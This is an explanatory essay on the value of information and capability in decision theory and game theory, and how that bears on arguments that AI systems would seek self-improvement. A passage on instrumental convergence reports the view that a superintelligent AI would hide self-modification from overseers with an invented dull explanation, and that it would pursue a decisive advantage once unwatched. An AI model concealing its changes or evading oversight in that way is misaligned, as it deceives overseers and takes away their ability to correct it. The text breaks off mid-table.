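# When more intelligence or information makes an agent worse off

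## The rule that free information and extra ability never hurt

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know everything relevant to the choice. One of its basic results concerns the value of information, which is the expected payoff of deciding with a piece of evidence minus the expected payoff of deciding without it. When the evidence is free, this value is never negative for an ideal agent acting alone. People often make a similar argument about capability, meaning what an agent can do or compute, as distinct from what it has learned about the world. They argue that gaining an ability cannot leave an agent worse off, because it can still do everything it could do before.

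Both arguments sound like common sense, and they underlie much thinking about rational agents, including the claim that almost any capable AI would want to improve itself. But economists, philosophers and computer scientists have found exceptions. A player in a game can lose because the other players know what it knows, and a reasoner with limited computing power can make a worse decision by thinking more. Such cases violate an assumption of the standard proof, which is short enough that it is easy to see where each assumption is used.

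### States, acts and probabilities

The usual model of a decision comes from the statistician Leonard Savage. Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, a book first published in 1954, separated the states of the world, which the agent does not control, from the acts open to the agent. An act together with a state fixes a consequence. The agent gives each state s a probability P(s), and a number U(a, s), the utility, measures how good it is for the agent to have done a when the state is s. The expected utility of an act is the average of its utilities, weighted by the probabilities of the states:

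EU(a) = Σₛ P(s) · U(a, s)

In this theory, a rational agent picks an act whose expected utility is at least as high as any other's. The agent doesn't need to have these numbers in mind, because Savage proved that anyone whose preferences among acts meet a few coherence conditions chooses as if maximizing expected utility under some probability function and some utility function (Torsell 2024, *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*).

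Most of what follows uses one toy case. An agent has to guess whether the actual state is A or B. It gives A probability 0.6 and B probability 0.4. A correct guess has utility 1 and a wrong guess has utility 0. Guessing A has expected utility 0.6 and guessing B has 0.4, so the agent guesses A, and the problem is worth 0.6 to it.

Now add a free signal that is right 80% of the time, whichever state is actual. There are four ways things can turn out, with these probabilities:

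| | Signal "A" | Signal "B" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| State B | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Total | 0.56 | 0.44 | 1.00 |

An agent that conditionalises on evidence e sets its new probability for each state s to its old conditional probability, P(s | e) = P(s and e) / P(e). If the signal is "A", the agent's probability for state A rises from 0.6 to 0.48/0.56, about 0.86. If the signal is "B", its probability for state B rises from 0.4 to 0.32/0.44, about 0.73.

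So far the agent has acted alone. Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Each player has a set of strategies, and a strategy is a complete plan for every situation the player might meet. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road are in equilibrium if both keep left or if both keep right. The chance of rain does not depend on what a lone agent knows about it, but in a game, other players' actions depend on what they expect. A change in one player's information or abilities can therefore move the equilibrium, so measuring its value to that player requires comparing the old equilibrium with the new one.

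### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good published the standard proof about free information in a three-page note in 1967. He was answering a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer had raised ten years earlier. On one view, a probability is a relation between a hypothesis and a body of evidence. A horse's chance of winning relative to a little evidence is then just as correct as its chance relative to a lot of evidence, and it is not obvious why a bettor should prefer to act on the second figure. Good's answer, as Torsell reconstructs it, was that the preference follows from maximising expected utility.

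An agent can choose among its acts now, or it can first learn, for free, which of several possible results e holds and then choose among the same acts. Good's theorem is that learning first has at least as high an expected utility as choosing now.

To prove it, first rewrite the expected utility of any single act as an average over the results the agent might have learned. Since P(s) = Σₑ P(e) · P(s | e),

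EU(a) = Σₑ P(e) · EU(a | e)

where EU(a | e) is the expected utility of a computed with the probabilities the agent would have after learning e. An agent that decides now must pick one act for all results at once, so the best it can do is

maxₐ Σₑ P(e) · EU(a | e).

An agent that looks first can pick a different act for each result, and it can expect

Σₑ P(e) · maxₐ EU(a | e).

Let a\* be the best act for the uninformed agent. For any result e, the best act given e is at least as good, given e, as a\*, because a\* is one of the options. Multiplying the values of both acts by P(e) and summing over all results shows that the second expression is at least as large as the first. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* summarizes this proof as a comparison between the maximum of an average and the average of the maxima.

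Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, offer an analogy for readers who find the algebra hard to follow. A government wants to maximize total after-tax income and can choose from several tax schemes. It could impose the one scheme that is best for the whole country, or give each region the scheme that is best for that region. The second policy cannot produce a lower total, because no region does worse under it.

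In the toy case, the agent that looks first guesses A after the signal "A" and B after the signal "B". It is right with probability 0.48 + 0.32 = 0.8. Without the signal it would be right with probability 0.6, so the value of the information is 0.2.

That gain holds only in expectation. With probability 0.12, the state is A and the signal is "B", so an agent that looks guesses wrong when it would otherwise have guessed right. With probability 0.32, the state is B and the signal corrects a mistake. The expected gain of 0.2 is the difference between these probabilities. An agent that looks and is misled has had bad luck, which the theorem doesn't rule out.

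Free evidence does not always bring a gain. If the signal were right only 55% of the time, the agent would still think A more likely than B after seeing "B" (the joint probabilities are 0.27 and 0.22). It would guess A whatever the signal, so the signal would be worth nothing. The inequality is strict only if there is some chance that the evidence changes the decision. Skyrms states the condition this way in *The Value of Knowledge*. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, describes the exception as the case in which the evidence is probabilistically independent of the states. This is a little too narrow, since the 55% signal does bear on the state but is still worthless here.

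### Ramsey's curve

Others saw this before Good. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had a version in the 1920s, in two manuscript pages published only decades later as Ramsey (1990), *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*. Savage and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson also saw it after Ramsey and before Good. Torsell has recently drawn attention back to Hosiasson's 1931 paper on repeated bets.

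Ramsey's argument is useful alongside Good's because it can be drawn as a graph. Let φ(p) be the agent's expected utility when it gives some proposition probability p and chooses the best action given that probability. Ramsey showed that φ is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph lies on or above the graph. In the toy case, where p is the probability of state A, φ(p) is the larger of p and 1 − p, so its graph is a V with its lowest point at p = 0.5.

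Evidence can move the agent's p up or down, but the values it might move to, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the current one. With the 80% signal, p goes to 0.86 with probability 0.56 or to 0.27 with probability 0.44, and these average to 0.6, where it began. If the agent looks, it can expect the average of the curve's heights at 0.86 and 0.27, weighted the same way. That average lies on the straight line between those two points on the curve, directly above p = 0.6. The line's height there is 0.8 and the curve's is 0.6, and the gap of 0.2 is the value of the information.

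Ramsey concluded that the gap is always positive unless the evidence is irrelevant to the proposition. This is stronger than Good's result because Ramsey's agent can adjust its action continuously. Any shift in probability calls for some small change in what the agent does, so the curve has no straight stretches. An agent with a short list of acts has a curve made of straight pieces, and it gains nothing from evidence, such as the 55% signal, that only moves it along a single piece.

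### Freedom to ignore, and Blackwell on noise

Savage's argument for the rule needs no inequality. He compares a basic problem, in which the agent simply chooses an act, with a derived problem, in which it will observe something first and so chooses among plans that specify an act for each possible result. Some of these plans prescribe the same act whatever the result; in Savage's words, "the person is free to ignore the observation." Every option in the basic problem is therefore also available in the derived one.

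The toy case has four plans. Always guessing A is worth 0.6, always guessing B is worth 0.4, following the signal is worth 0.8, and doing the opposite of the signal is worth 0.2. An agent without the signal can choose only between the first two. Savage's example is a shopper who may buy up to three pounds of grapes without being sure whether they are poor, fair or excellent. With no further evidence, the best purchase is one pound, worth 1 unit of utility. If the shopper can first taste a few, with five possible impressions, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 plans. The best of them is to buy more the better the grapes taste, which is worth about 1.26, so tasting adds about 0.26. Knowing the quality for certain would raise the total to 2.

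The argument has two steps. First, the information adds plans to the agent's list. Second, the agent will carry out the best plan on the list, even though it will choose later, with different probabilities. The second step holds because an agent that conditionalises and then maximises expected utility will pick, after each result, exactly the act that the best plan prescribes for that result. The slogan that an agent is free to ignore the evidence leaves out this second step, and several of the known exceptions arise when it fails.

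Good's theorem compares some evidence with none, whereas the statistician David Blackwell compared two sources of evidence. In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), he called one experiment more informative than another if, in every decision problem, a decision maker can achieve with the first any pattern of expected losses achievable with the second. He proved that the first is at least as informative if the second is just the first with noise added, so that someone could produce its results by randomly scrambling those of the first.

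A clean signal cannot be worse to have than a noisy version of it, again because the agent is free to add the noise itself. If a faulty wire flips the 80% signal one time in ten, the signal is right with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, which is now the best the agent can expect. An agent with the clean signal could get the same result by rolling a ten-sided die and flipping the signal whenever the die shows a one.

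The converse also holds. If one source is at least as useful as another for every lone decision maker, whatever the probabilities and payoffs, then the second must be a noisy version of the first. Blackwell proved this for two states in 1951. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) gave a new proof of two other statisticians' result for any number of states and removed its restriction to experiments with finitely many outcomes. Many pairs of sources are not related in this way, and the rule that more information is never worse does not apply to them. For example, a test for one disease and a test for another are each better for some decisions, so neither is more informative overall.

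### From information to capability

The argument that extra ability never hurts is even shorter. If one set of options includes another, the best option in the larger set is at least as good as the best in the smaller, because the smaller set's best option is still available. Savage left this as an exercise.

If the guessing agent gains a new act, a hedge that pays 0.7 in either state, the problem's value without the signal rises from 0.6 to 0.7. With the signal it stays at 0.8, since guessing is better than hedging after either result. Suppose the new act is instead a bold bet that pays 2 if the state is B and loses 1 if the state is A. Without the signal, the bet has an expected utility of 0.2, so the agent ignores it and still gets 0.6 from guessing. With the signal, the agent takes the bet whenever the result is "B", which raises the problem's value from 0.8 to 1. Extra ability can substitute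 for information or make it more valuable, and it doesn't lower the problem's value in either case.

The same applies to computing ability. Suppose the 80% signal is encrypted, and decoding it takes a great deal of arithmetic. An agent that can't do the arithmetic can use only the plans that ignore the signal and gets 0.6, while an agent that can do it has all four plans and gets 0.8. On this account, better computing gives the agent more plans that it can carry out.

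The two claims are closely related. Savage described an observation as something that extends the set of acts, which makes free information a special case of extra options. Gossner (2010), in *Ability and knowledge*, proved that in games, extra ability can also be treated as extra knowledge, as far as the lists of strategies go. If some players have more strategies in one game than in another, there are two matching games of incomplete information in which those players simply know more in the first than in the second.

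The claims about information and ability remain separate because they need different support. The argument from a longer list of options doesn't use signals or conditionalising, but it does require every old option to stay on the list at its old value. This is easy to grant with a signal, since the acts are the same as before. With a new ability, it depends on the agent and its surroundings, so it has to be established case by case.

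Good's theorem does not cover extra intelligence. It assumes an agent that obeys the laws of probability, which give every mathematical truth probability 1 from the start. Such an agent would have read the cipher at once, and computing more could not teach it anything. The theorem therefore cannot by itself show that computing more is worthwhile for a less than ideal agent.

Skyrms partly closed this gap. Suppose an agent expects its probabilities to change but cannot say what will change them, perhaps because it is only going to think. Skyrms required one condition, labelled M, under which the agent's present probability for any proposition, supposing it ends up with certain later probabilities, equals the later probability of that proposition. This means the agent trusts the process that will change its probabilities. Its present probabilities are then the average of the ones it may come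 to have, and Good's inequality follows from the convexity of Ramsey's curve, as before. So the theorem extends to learning by pure thought, provided that the thinking uses up nothing the agent values and that the agent has grounds to trust where it will lead, both of which are substantial conditions for a mind with limits.

### What the arguments assume

Between them the two arguments rest on seven assumptions. Each of them can fail.

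1. The agent has one probability function. Every state gets an exact number, and the agent uses the same numbers to assess deciding now and deciding later. An agent with only a range of probabilities for a state has no single average to compare.

2. The agent maximises expected utility in Savage's sense, both now and after the evidence or the new ability arrives. Skyrms notes that Good's theorem fails in a rival theory, Richard Jeffrey's, which weights consequences by their probability conditional on the act.

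3. The agent is certain that it will conditionalise. It is not enough that it will in fact do so. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, shows that an agent with doubts on this score can be rationally required to turn free evidence down. The possible results must also exclude one another and cover every case, and the agent must be able to tell which of them it has received. The bare argument from extra options needs only the weaker certainty that the agent will later choose well.

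4. Acts and states are independent. Neither looking nor acquiring an ability changes how probable the states are. Striking a match to find out whether it is dry breaks this condition.

5. Thinking costs nothing. "Free" has to cover the use of the evidence as well as its collection, and Ahmed and Salow count time and lost opportunities among the costs along with money. Savage was willing to count distress too, as with a patient who would rather not know whether an illness is fatal.

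6. Preferences are stable. The utilities by which the agent will choose later are the ones by which it now judges that choice, and learning something does not itself change how good an act is in a given state.

7. Nobody reacts to what the agent knows or can do. Wheeler quotes the game theorist Martin Osborne on the difference this makes. A lone decision maker can ignore unwelcome information, while a player in a game may be worse off for having it if the other players know that it does.

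## The view that almost any agent would want to improve itself

Two years before his note on free information, I. J. Good wrote about a machine that could design better machines. He expected it to set off an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The idea stayed theoretical for half a century. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) reports that AI companies are now starting to pursue it. In a small trial, Conitzer, as an ordinary user, asked an AI system to train a language model from scratch and then improve it. The system did both with almost no guidance, although the model it built was far weaker than the system.

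The trial bears on whether an AI can build another AI, but not on whether it would choose to do so unasked. The usual answer is that almost any capable agent would, whatever its goal. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, disputes that answer but grants that most forecasts of AI risk assume it. Here, an agent "wants" to improve itself if it would choose to do so as a means to its goal, whether or not it has feelings.

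### Omohundro's argument from efficiency

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the argument its best-known early form in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007; published in conference proceedings in 2008). He used "drive" to mean a tendency that an AI system will have unless something explicitly counteracts it. His running example is a robot whose only goal is to play good chess.

In a March 2008 talk, which he later posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro explained why such a robot would want to improve itself. Most actions affect one game, but a change to the robot's own software affects every later game, so a faster search algorithm makes the robot better "forever". In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he added that an efficiency improvement uses resources only once but benefits the system for its whole lifetime, so the system gains most by making it early.

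For example, suppose the agent in the guessing problem must guess many times, each time about a new state with a new encrypted signal, and learning to decode the signals lowers its utility by 5, once. Decoding raises the value of each guess from 0.6 to 0.8, so it makes up for that loss after 25 guesses. An agent with 1,000 guesses left should therefore learn to decode, for a net gain of 195, but an agent with only 10 left should not. On this reasoning, the more decisions an agent has left to make, the more reason it has to improve itself.

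Self-modification is also dangerous to the agent because its effects last so long. If a change subtly alters the robot's goals, it may behave badly by its present standards for the rest of its existence. Omohundro therefore expected such systems to study themselves closely and spell out their goals before changing anything. Suppose the decoding upgrade might reverse the agent's goal, so that it would read the signals and then guess wrong on purpose. Each guess would then be worth 0.2. Leaving aside its cost, the upgrade is still worth having if the chance of a reversal is below one third. Salib's case against self-improvement starts from this kind of risk.

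Omohundro also thought that self-improvement would make agents more rational. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste its fuel. Rivals have a reason to find and exploit such flaws, but competition removes only the flaws that somebody is already exploiting. A system that can inspect its own design can look for all of them, and Omohundro expected it to remove them unless the drawbacks of doing so were too great. The result would be close to the ideal agent of Good's theorem.

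Omohundro allowed for exceptions. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he mentioned "perverse" goals, such as the goal of turning oneself off, but set them aside as irrelevant to most real systems. The 2008 talk includes another case, which he credited to Carl Shulman. In a conflict, an agent might deter an attacker by making itself want revenge, even when taking it would harm the agent, and letting the attacker see the change. Omohundro presented this as an odd case in which an agent would change its goals. He didn't ask whether an agent might have a similar reason to limit its intelligence.

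### Bostrom's thesis, premise by premise

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the argument more general in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He distinguished an agent's final goals, which it values for their own sake, from its instrumental goals, which it values as means. He held that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so knowing that a machine is intelligent doesn't reveal its final goals. But some instrumental goals are convergent, meaning that they are useful for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, and Bostrom inferred that many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them. He listed survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better technology, more resources and cognitive enhancement.

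Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He argued that improving this skill will "tend to" improve an agent's decisions, making the agent more likely to reach its final goals. He therefore expected many kinds of agent to seek cognitive enhancement and, for similar reasons, to value many kinds of information.

Together, Omohundro and Bostrom's reasoning can be set out like this:

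1. The agent has a final goal, and its success depends on decisions that it has yet to make.
2. Better information improves those decisions, or at least never makes them worse.
3. Better prediction and planning usually improve them as well.
4. The agent can gain both without changing its final goal.
5. The gain exceeds the cost, because the agent pays once and benefits in every later decision.
6. The agent understands itself well enough to see this, and acts on it.
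7. So the agent will try to improve itself. Since no premise depends on what the final goal is, the same goes for agents with most other goals.

Only premise 2 depends on the value of information being non-negative. As worded, premise 2 is Good's theorem, so it needs all the theorem's assumptions. The theorem doesn't cover premise 3, which needs only the weaker claim that better planning usually helps.

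Even if free information can sometimes hurt, a defender can still defend the argument by weakening premise 2 to "better information usually improves those decisions" and weakening the conclusion to match. Bostrom's own wording is already that weak. The weaker argument depends on how often information and planning help, which a theorem about ideal agents can't settle.

Premise 6 is easy to overlook. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, points out that a program won't see computing power as useful unless it understands that it is a program and that it tends to do better with more resources. However, a system could come to seek computing power with less insight than this. If programmers add computing power and the system's results improve, training may reinforce whatever behaviour led to the addition.

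### Bostrom's own exceptions

Bostrom listed exceptions immediately after making his argument. Enhancement is pointless in some of them and harmful in others.

Bostrom began with forms of coherence that are of no use to an agent. Suppose exactly one of A and B is true, and an agent gives each a probability of 0.6. This breaks the laws of probability, since the two numbers should add up to 1. A bookmaker could sell the agent a bet on each for 0.6, with the winning bet paying 1. The agent would think both prices fair, pay 1.2 in total and get back exactly 1. But an agent that never meets a clever bookmaker, or that has a policy of not betting, loses little by keeping the flaw and saves the effort of fixing it. Omohundro expected agents to remove such flaws wherever they had the resources to, but Bostrom saw no strong general reason for them to do so.

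An agent with reliable expert advice may also have little need for intelligence of its own. If an adviser decodes the signals in the guessing problem for free, the agent gains nothing by learning to decode them. Bostrom concluded that such an agent may be indifferent to enhancement, which is weaker than being averse to it.

An agent that would otherwise be indifferent to knowledge can have reason to avoid it, because knowledge takes time and effort to acquire, and then takes up storage and processing. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. An agent also doesn't gain from knowledge if one of its final goals is to be ignorant of it, as when a reader wants to reach the end of a detective novel without knowing who did it.

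The remaining exceptions involve other agents. Bostrom had described them a page earlier, as three reasons for an agent to change its final goals. The first is strategic commitment. An agent may miss out on good deals if potential partners can't trust it to keep its word, so it may gain by adopting promise-keeping as a final goal and letting others verify the change. Second, the change also works as a signal, since others draw conclusions from what they can see of the agent's goals. Third, others may have preferences about its goals, which the agent may want to satisfy or frustrate. In the passage on enhancement, Bostrom extended all three reasons to knowledge and intelligence in half a sentence, without an example. It is fairly clear how a visible change of goals can win trust, but how visible ignorance or weakness could do the same needs more explanation.

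In a footnote, Bostrom warned that the formal models behind the rule about free information rest on idealisations that often fail in the real world. He named two: that knowledge is neither good nor bad in itself, and that agents "are not transparent to other agents". Transparency is the degree to which others can see what an agent knows, wants or can do.

Bostrom wrote that each of these exceptions often applies to humans, and that commitments, signals and other people's preferences about what we know often matter more to us than simple cognitive gains. In a later survey, *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) listed self-improvement as a common instrumental goal and noted exceptions, "especially in game-theoretic situations". Two pages later, they wrote that it would be an instrumental goal of almost any artificial general intelligence, without mentioning the exceptions.

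### The case in which the pull is strongest

Bostrom singled out one kind of situation in which a rational agent would value cognitive enhancement very highly. The agent's final goals are fairly unbounded, so there is always more to achieve, and it is in a position to become the first superintelligence. Becoming the first could give it a decisive advantage over everyone else, which would let it use whatever cosmic resources are within reach and shape the future of Earth-originating life according to its preferences.

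Under these conditions, most of the exceptions no longer apply. The resources needed for learning and storage are trivial compared with so large a gain. No available adviser could replace the intelligence that the agent would gain. Once it had a decisive advantage, it would have little reason to care how others responded. Before then, transparency could still matter, because rivals and overseers might notice what the agent was doing and try to stop it.

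In another footnote, Bostrom gave reasons why even an agent with no rivals might not develop some technology. The agent might foresee no use for the technology, judge that it would take too many resources, or have a final goal that rules it out. It might also fear for its own internal stability, or have committed earlier not to develop the technology. All of these reasons could apply to technology for enhancing the agent's own mind.

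On the other hand, even an agent with a modest goal may have some reason to acquire more resources. Bostrom imagined an agent that wants only to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check the count again and again. Each check is worth less than the last, so a small disadvantage to checking again would be enough to stop it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the argument in the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, they write that whatever you want, you can "probably" achieve it better by making yourself smarter, and that AIs able to improve themselves probably will. This version uses the looser claim in premise 3 instead of Good's theorem.

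Yudkowsky and Soares add two qualifications in the supplement's *Instrumental Convergence*. A superintelligence would build better versions of itself only as far as it could keep them aligned with its own preferences, which answers Omohundro's worry about altered goals. It would also avoid alarming people or teaching them how to build competitors. For example, it might rewrite its code on the hardware it already had and invent a dull explanation for the change. They accept that others would react to a visible improvement, but assume that a capable enough AI could hide it.

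### Always useful, usually useful, or useful enough to predict

People who say that almost any agent would want to improve itself may be making stronger or weaker claims. The strongest is that self-improvement is useful to every agent in every situation. One counterexample would refute this, and Bostrom gave several. None of these writers believes it, and Arbital states that convergence is about defaults or a majority of cases.

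A more moderate claim is that self-improvement is usually useful. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives the name Goal Realization to the general claim that some things would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of goals and situations. Arbital sets a stricter test. It covers all the goals that a short computer program could specify, except those that are impractical to compute, and counts a strategy as convergent if the best available plans for at least 90% of them include it. The threshold is arbitrary, and nobody has carried out the count, but the test does rule out the common mistake of calling a strategy convergent just because it would work. A $20,000 plane ticket to San Francisco will get you there, but buying it is a bad plan if someone else sells the ticket for $400. Self-improvement likewise has to beat the alternatives, such as hiring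 an expert or using the same resources directly on the goal.

Arbital's test counts goals, but many of Bostrom's exceptions depend on the agent's situation. If a visible gain in knowledge would scare off a trading partner, it would do so whether the machine wants paperclips or diamonds. Such exceptions apply to agents with very different goals, so a strategy could pass a test averaged over situations and still fail for nearly every agent in one of them.

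For forecasting, the most important claim is that self-improvement is so useful that we can predict agents will pursue it. Thorstad calls the general version Goal Pursuit and notes that it doesn't follow from Goal Realization. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but that is no reason to expect a bank robbery from someone who also cares about other people and the law. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which defends a form of convergence, concedes to the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow that knowing the direction of a tendency but not its magnitude gives "an incentive, not a prediction". Arbital also denies that convergence is a forecast, since designers might deliberately build agents that lack the tendency.

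Bostrom's definition combines the moderate claim with the predictive one, since he infers that many agents are likely to pursue a means because it is useful. To predict whether an agent will improve itself, a forecaster also has to know how large the gain is, what else the agent cares about and what situation it is in. The situation is especially important for the first AI systems able to improve themselves, because their developers and rivals are likely to be watching them closely. If an improvement has disadvantages for these systems because they are being watched, a rule that holds for most agents in most situations may not predict well what they would do.

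## The view that a player can be hurt by what others know it knows

Bostrom did not explain how an agent could gain from being visibly ignorant. Game theorists have several worked examples, and Wheeler reproduces one of the simplest, a game from a textbook by Martin Osborne. In it, one player learns something true and useful without giving anything up, and both players end up worse off.

### Osborne's game

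The world is in one of two equally likely states. Player 1 picks a row, T or B, and Player 2 picks a column, L, M or R. Neither sees the other's choice before choosing. Each cell gives Player 1's payoff first and Player 2's second. Osborne's version allows any ε from 0 to 0.5, and these tables use 0.1.

| State 1 | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 1, 0.2 | 1, 0 | 1, 0.3 |
| B | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |

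| State 2 | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 1, 0.2 | 1, 0.3 | 1, 0 |
| B | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |

Player 1 always gets 1 from T, but gets 2 from B if Player 2 chooses L and 0 otherwise. For Player 2, L gives the same payoff in both states, while M and R each give a high payoff in one state and 0 in the other.

Suppose first that neither player knows the state. If Player 1 chooses T, Player 2 gets 0.2 from L and an average of 0.15 from M or R, each of which gives 0 or 0.3 with equal probability. If Player 1 chooses B, Player 2 gets 2 from L and an average of 1.5 from M or R. L is therefore Player 2's best choice whatever Player 1 does. Player 1 can work this out and so chooses B, and each player gets 2. This is the game's only equilibrium.

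Now suppose that Player 2 learns the state before choosing. Player 1 still doesn't know the state, but knows that Player 2 does. In state 1, R gives Player 2 more than L does: 0.3 instead of 0.2 if Player 1 chooses T, and 3 instead of 2 if Player 1 chooses B. In state 2, M is better than L by the same amounts. Player 2 will therefore never choose L. Player 1 can't tell whether to expect M or R, but B gives Player 1 nothing against either, so Player 1 chooses T. Player 1 now gets 1 and Player 2 gets 0.3.

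Learning the state lowers Player 2's payoff by 1.7 and Player 1's by 1. If someone offers Player 2 the information in public and for free, Player 2 should turn it down. The same is true for other values of ε, because an informed Player 2 gets 3ε, which is at most 1.5, while an uninformed Player 2 gets 2.

### Why Player 2 can't just ignore the information

Savage argued that an agent is free to ignore what it observes. Player 2 could try this by learning the state and then promising to choose L anyway. If Player 1 believed the promise, Player 1 would choose B and both would get 2, as before.

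But when Player 2 comes to choose, it gets 2 by keeping the promise and 3 by breaking it. If Player 1 has doubted the promise and chosen T, Player 2 gets 0.2 by keeping it and 0.3 by breaking it. Player 2 does better by breaking the promise in both cases, so Player 1, who knows this, has no reason to believe it. Player 2 needs a commitment, meaning a way to fix its choice of L so that it can't or won't change it later. Staying ignorant achieves this, because L is then Player 2's best choice and no promise is needed.

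Good's theorem still holds for each fixed choice by Player 1. Learning the state would raise Player 2's payoff from 2 to 3 if Player 1 were certain to choose B, and from 0.2 to 0.3 if Player 1 were certain to choose T. The harm comes from Player 1's switch from B to T, which lowers an informed Player 2's payoff from 3 to 0.3 and so outweighs the gain of 1 from the information. Wheeler traces the loss to a failure of act-state independence. Player 1's choice is one of the facts about the world that Player 2 doesn't know, and Player 2's decision to learn changes how likely each choice is.

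If Player 2 learned the state in secret, Player 1 would still choose B and Player 2 would get 3. This illustrates a general result by the game theorist Abraham Neyman that information cannot hurt a player if the others don't know the player has it (summarised in Whitmeyer, 2020, *In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?*).

Player 1's suspicion that Player 2 knows the state can hurt Player 2 as much as certainty would. Let q be the probability Player 1 assigns to Player 2 knowing the state. B gives Player 1 a payoff of 2 if Player 2 is ignorant and 0 if not, for an average of 2(1 − q), while T always gives 1. Player 1 chooses B if q is below one half and T if it is above. Once Player 1 switches to T, an informed Player 2 gets 0.3 and an ignorant one gets only 0.2, so Player 2 does worst when it is ignorant and cannot prove it.

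Wheeler compares the game to the market for used cars, which the economist George Akerlof made famous in 1970. Suppose a car is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one is worth 8 to its owner and 10 to a buyer, and a bad one is worth 2 to its owner and 4 to a buyer. If neither side knows which it is, the car is worth 5 on average to the owner and 7 to the buyer, so each can expect to gain 1 by trading at 6.

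If the buyer knows the owner has had the car inspected, that trade falls through. At a price of 6 the owner would sell only a bad car, so the buyer won't pay 6. An owner with a good car wants at least 8, which is more than the buyer would pay for a car that might be good or bad. Only bad cars are sold, at a price of perhaps 3, and each side's expected gain falls from 1 to 0.5. Dealers have addressed the problem by certifying their cars and offering warranties, which brings buyers closer to knowing what dealers know. Wheeler points out that it would also be solved if dealers knew no more than their customers.

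### News that destroys insurance

Ana and Ben know that one of them is about to receive £100 and the other nothing, with each equally likely to get the money. For both of them, the utility of an amount of money is its square root, so a further pound matters less the more they have. If they agree beforehand to split the money, each is certain to get £50, which has a utility of √50, or about 7.07. Without an agreement, each has an even chance of a utility of 10 or 0, an average of 5, so they both want the agreement.

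If somebody announces the winner before they can agree, the winner has no reason to share and the loser has nothing to offer. Before the announcement, each can therefore expect a utility of only 5. The news is true and free, but it makes both worse off by 2.07. Since a certain 25 is also worth 5, each would give up as much as half of their 50 to stop the announcement. The announcement does no harm if it comes after they have signed.

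Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect, after Hirshleifer's *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971). In a passage quoted in the blog post *social value of homo economicus* (2009), Hirshleifer asked how much a whole community should pay an outsider to tell everyone at once which future state will come about, and answered "NONE". For Ana and Ben the news is worth less than nothing, because it comes early enough to block a trade they both want. Public news is often useful in other ways. A flood warning lets people move their furniture upstairs even if it also makes flood insurance impossible to buy, and whether they are better off depends on which effect matters more.

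When Ana and Ben both hear the news, their agreement collapses because the winner backs out. It also collapses if only one of them learns the result and the other knows this, which is closer to Player 2's problem. Suppose Ana finds out who will get the money, and Ben knows that she has found out. Ana will agree to share only if she is going to get nothing, so an offer from Ben would take effect only when he was the winner. He would get 7.07 half of the time and 0 the other half, for an average of about 3.54. He does better to make no offer and expect 5, which leaves Ana with an expected 5 as well.

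If Ben didn't know that Ana knew, she would accept his offer when she was about to lose and make an excuse to refuse it when she was about to win. On average she would get about 8.54. She gets 7.07 when both are ignorant, so the knowledge leaves her 1.46 better off on average if Ben doesn't suspect it and 2.07 worse off if he knows about it.

### Seeing the other player's move

The harmful information so far has been about the state of the world, but a player can also be hurt by seeing what the other player has done. *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information* (Young and Belmonte, 2020) gives an example that resembles hide-and-seek. A hider picks one of two places, and a guesser tries to name it. If the guess is right, the guesser gets 4 and the hider loses 1. If it is wrong, the guesser gets 0 and the hider gets 2. The hider can also stay out of the game,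 and then both get 0.

If the guesser has to guess blind, both players choose each place half the time. On average, the guesser gets 2 and the hider gets 0.5, which is better for the hider than staying out.

If the guesser instead sees the hider's choice before guessing, it will always be right, so a hider who enters is sure to lose 1. The hider therefore stays out, and both get 0. The guesser would like to promise to guess blind, but this promise is no more credible than Player 2's in Osborne's game. Once the hider has entered, the guesser can raise its payoff from 2 to 4 by using what it has seen.

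### When a little information helps and more of it hurts

In this game, complete information is worse for the guesser than none. Young and Belmonte studied the cases in between by adding an "oracle" that sells information. The more the guesser chooses to pay, the more likely the oracle is to reveal the hider's place. The oracle never gives a wrong answer, but it may stay silent, in which case the guesser guesses blind.

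Let I be the chance that the oracle answers. If the hider always enters, the guesser gets 4 with an answer and 2 on average without one, for an overall average of 2 + 2I, less the payment. The hider loses 1 if the oracle answers and gains 0.5 on average if it doesn't, for an overall average of 0.5 − 1.5I. As long as I is below one third, the hider gains by entering, so the information helps the guesser at the hider's expense. At one third the hider's expected gain is zero, and above that the hider would stay out.

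What the guesser ends up with depends on how much the oracle charges. In one case that Young and Belmonte plot, the price rises with the square of the chance, so doubling the chance costs four times as much. Their formulas then give these results:

| Price of a one-in-three chance | Chance the guesser buys | Amount paid | How often the hider enters | Guesser's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
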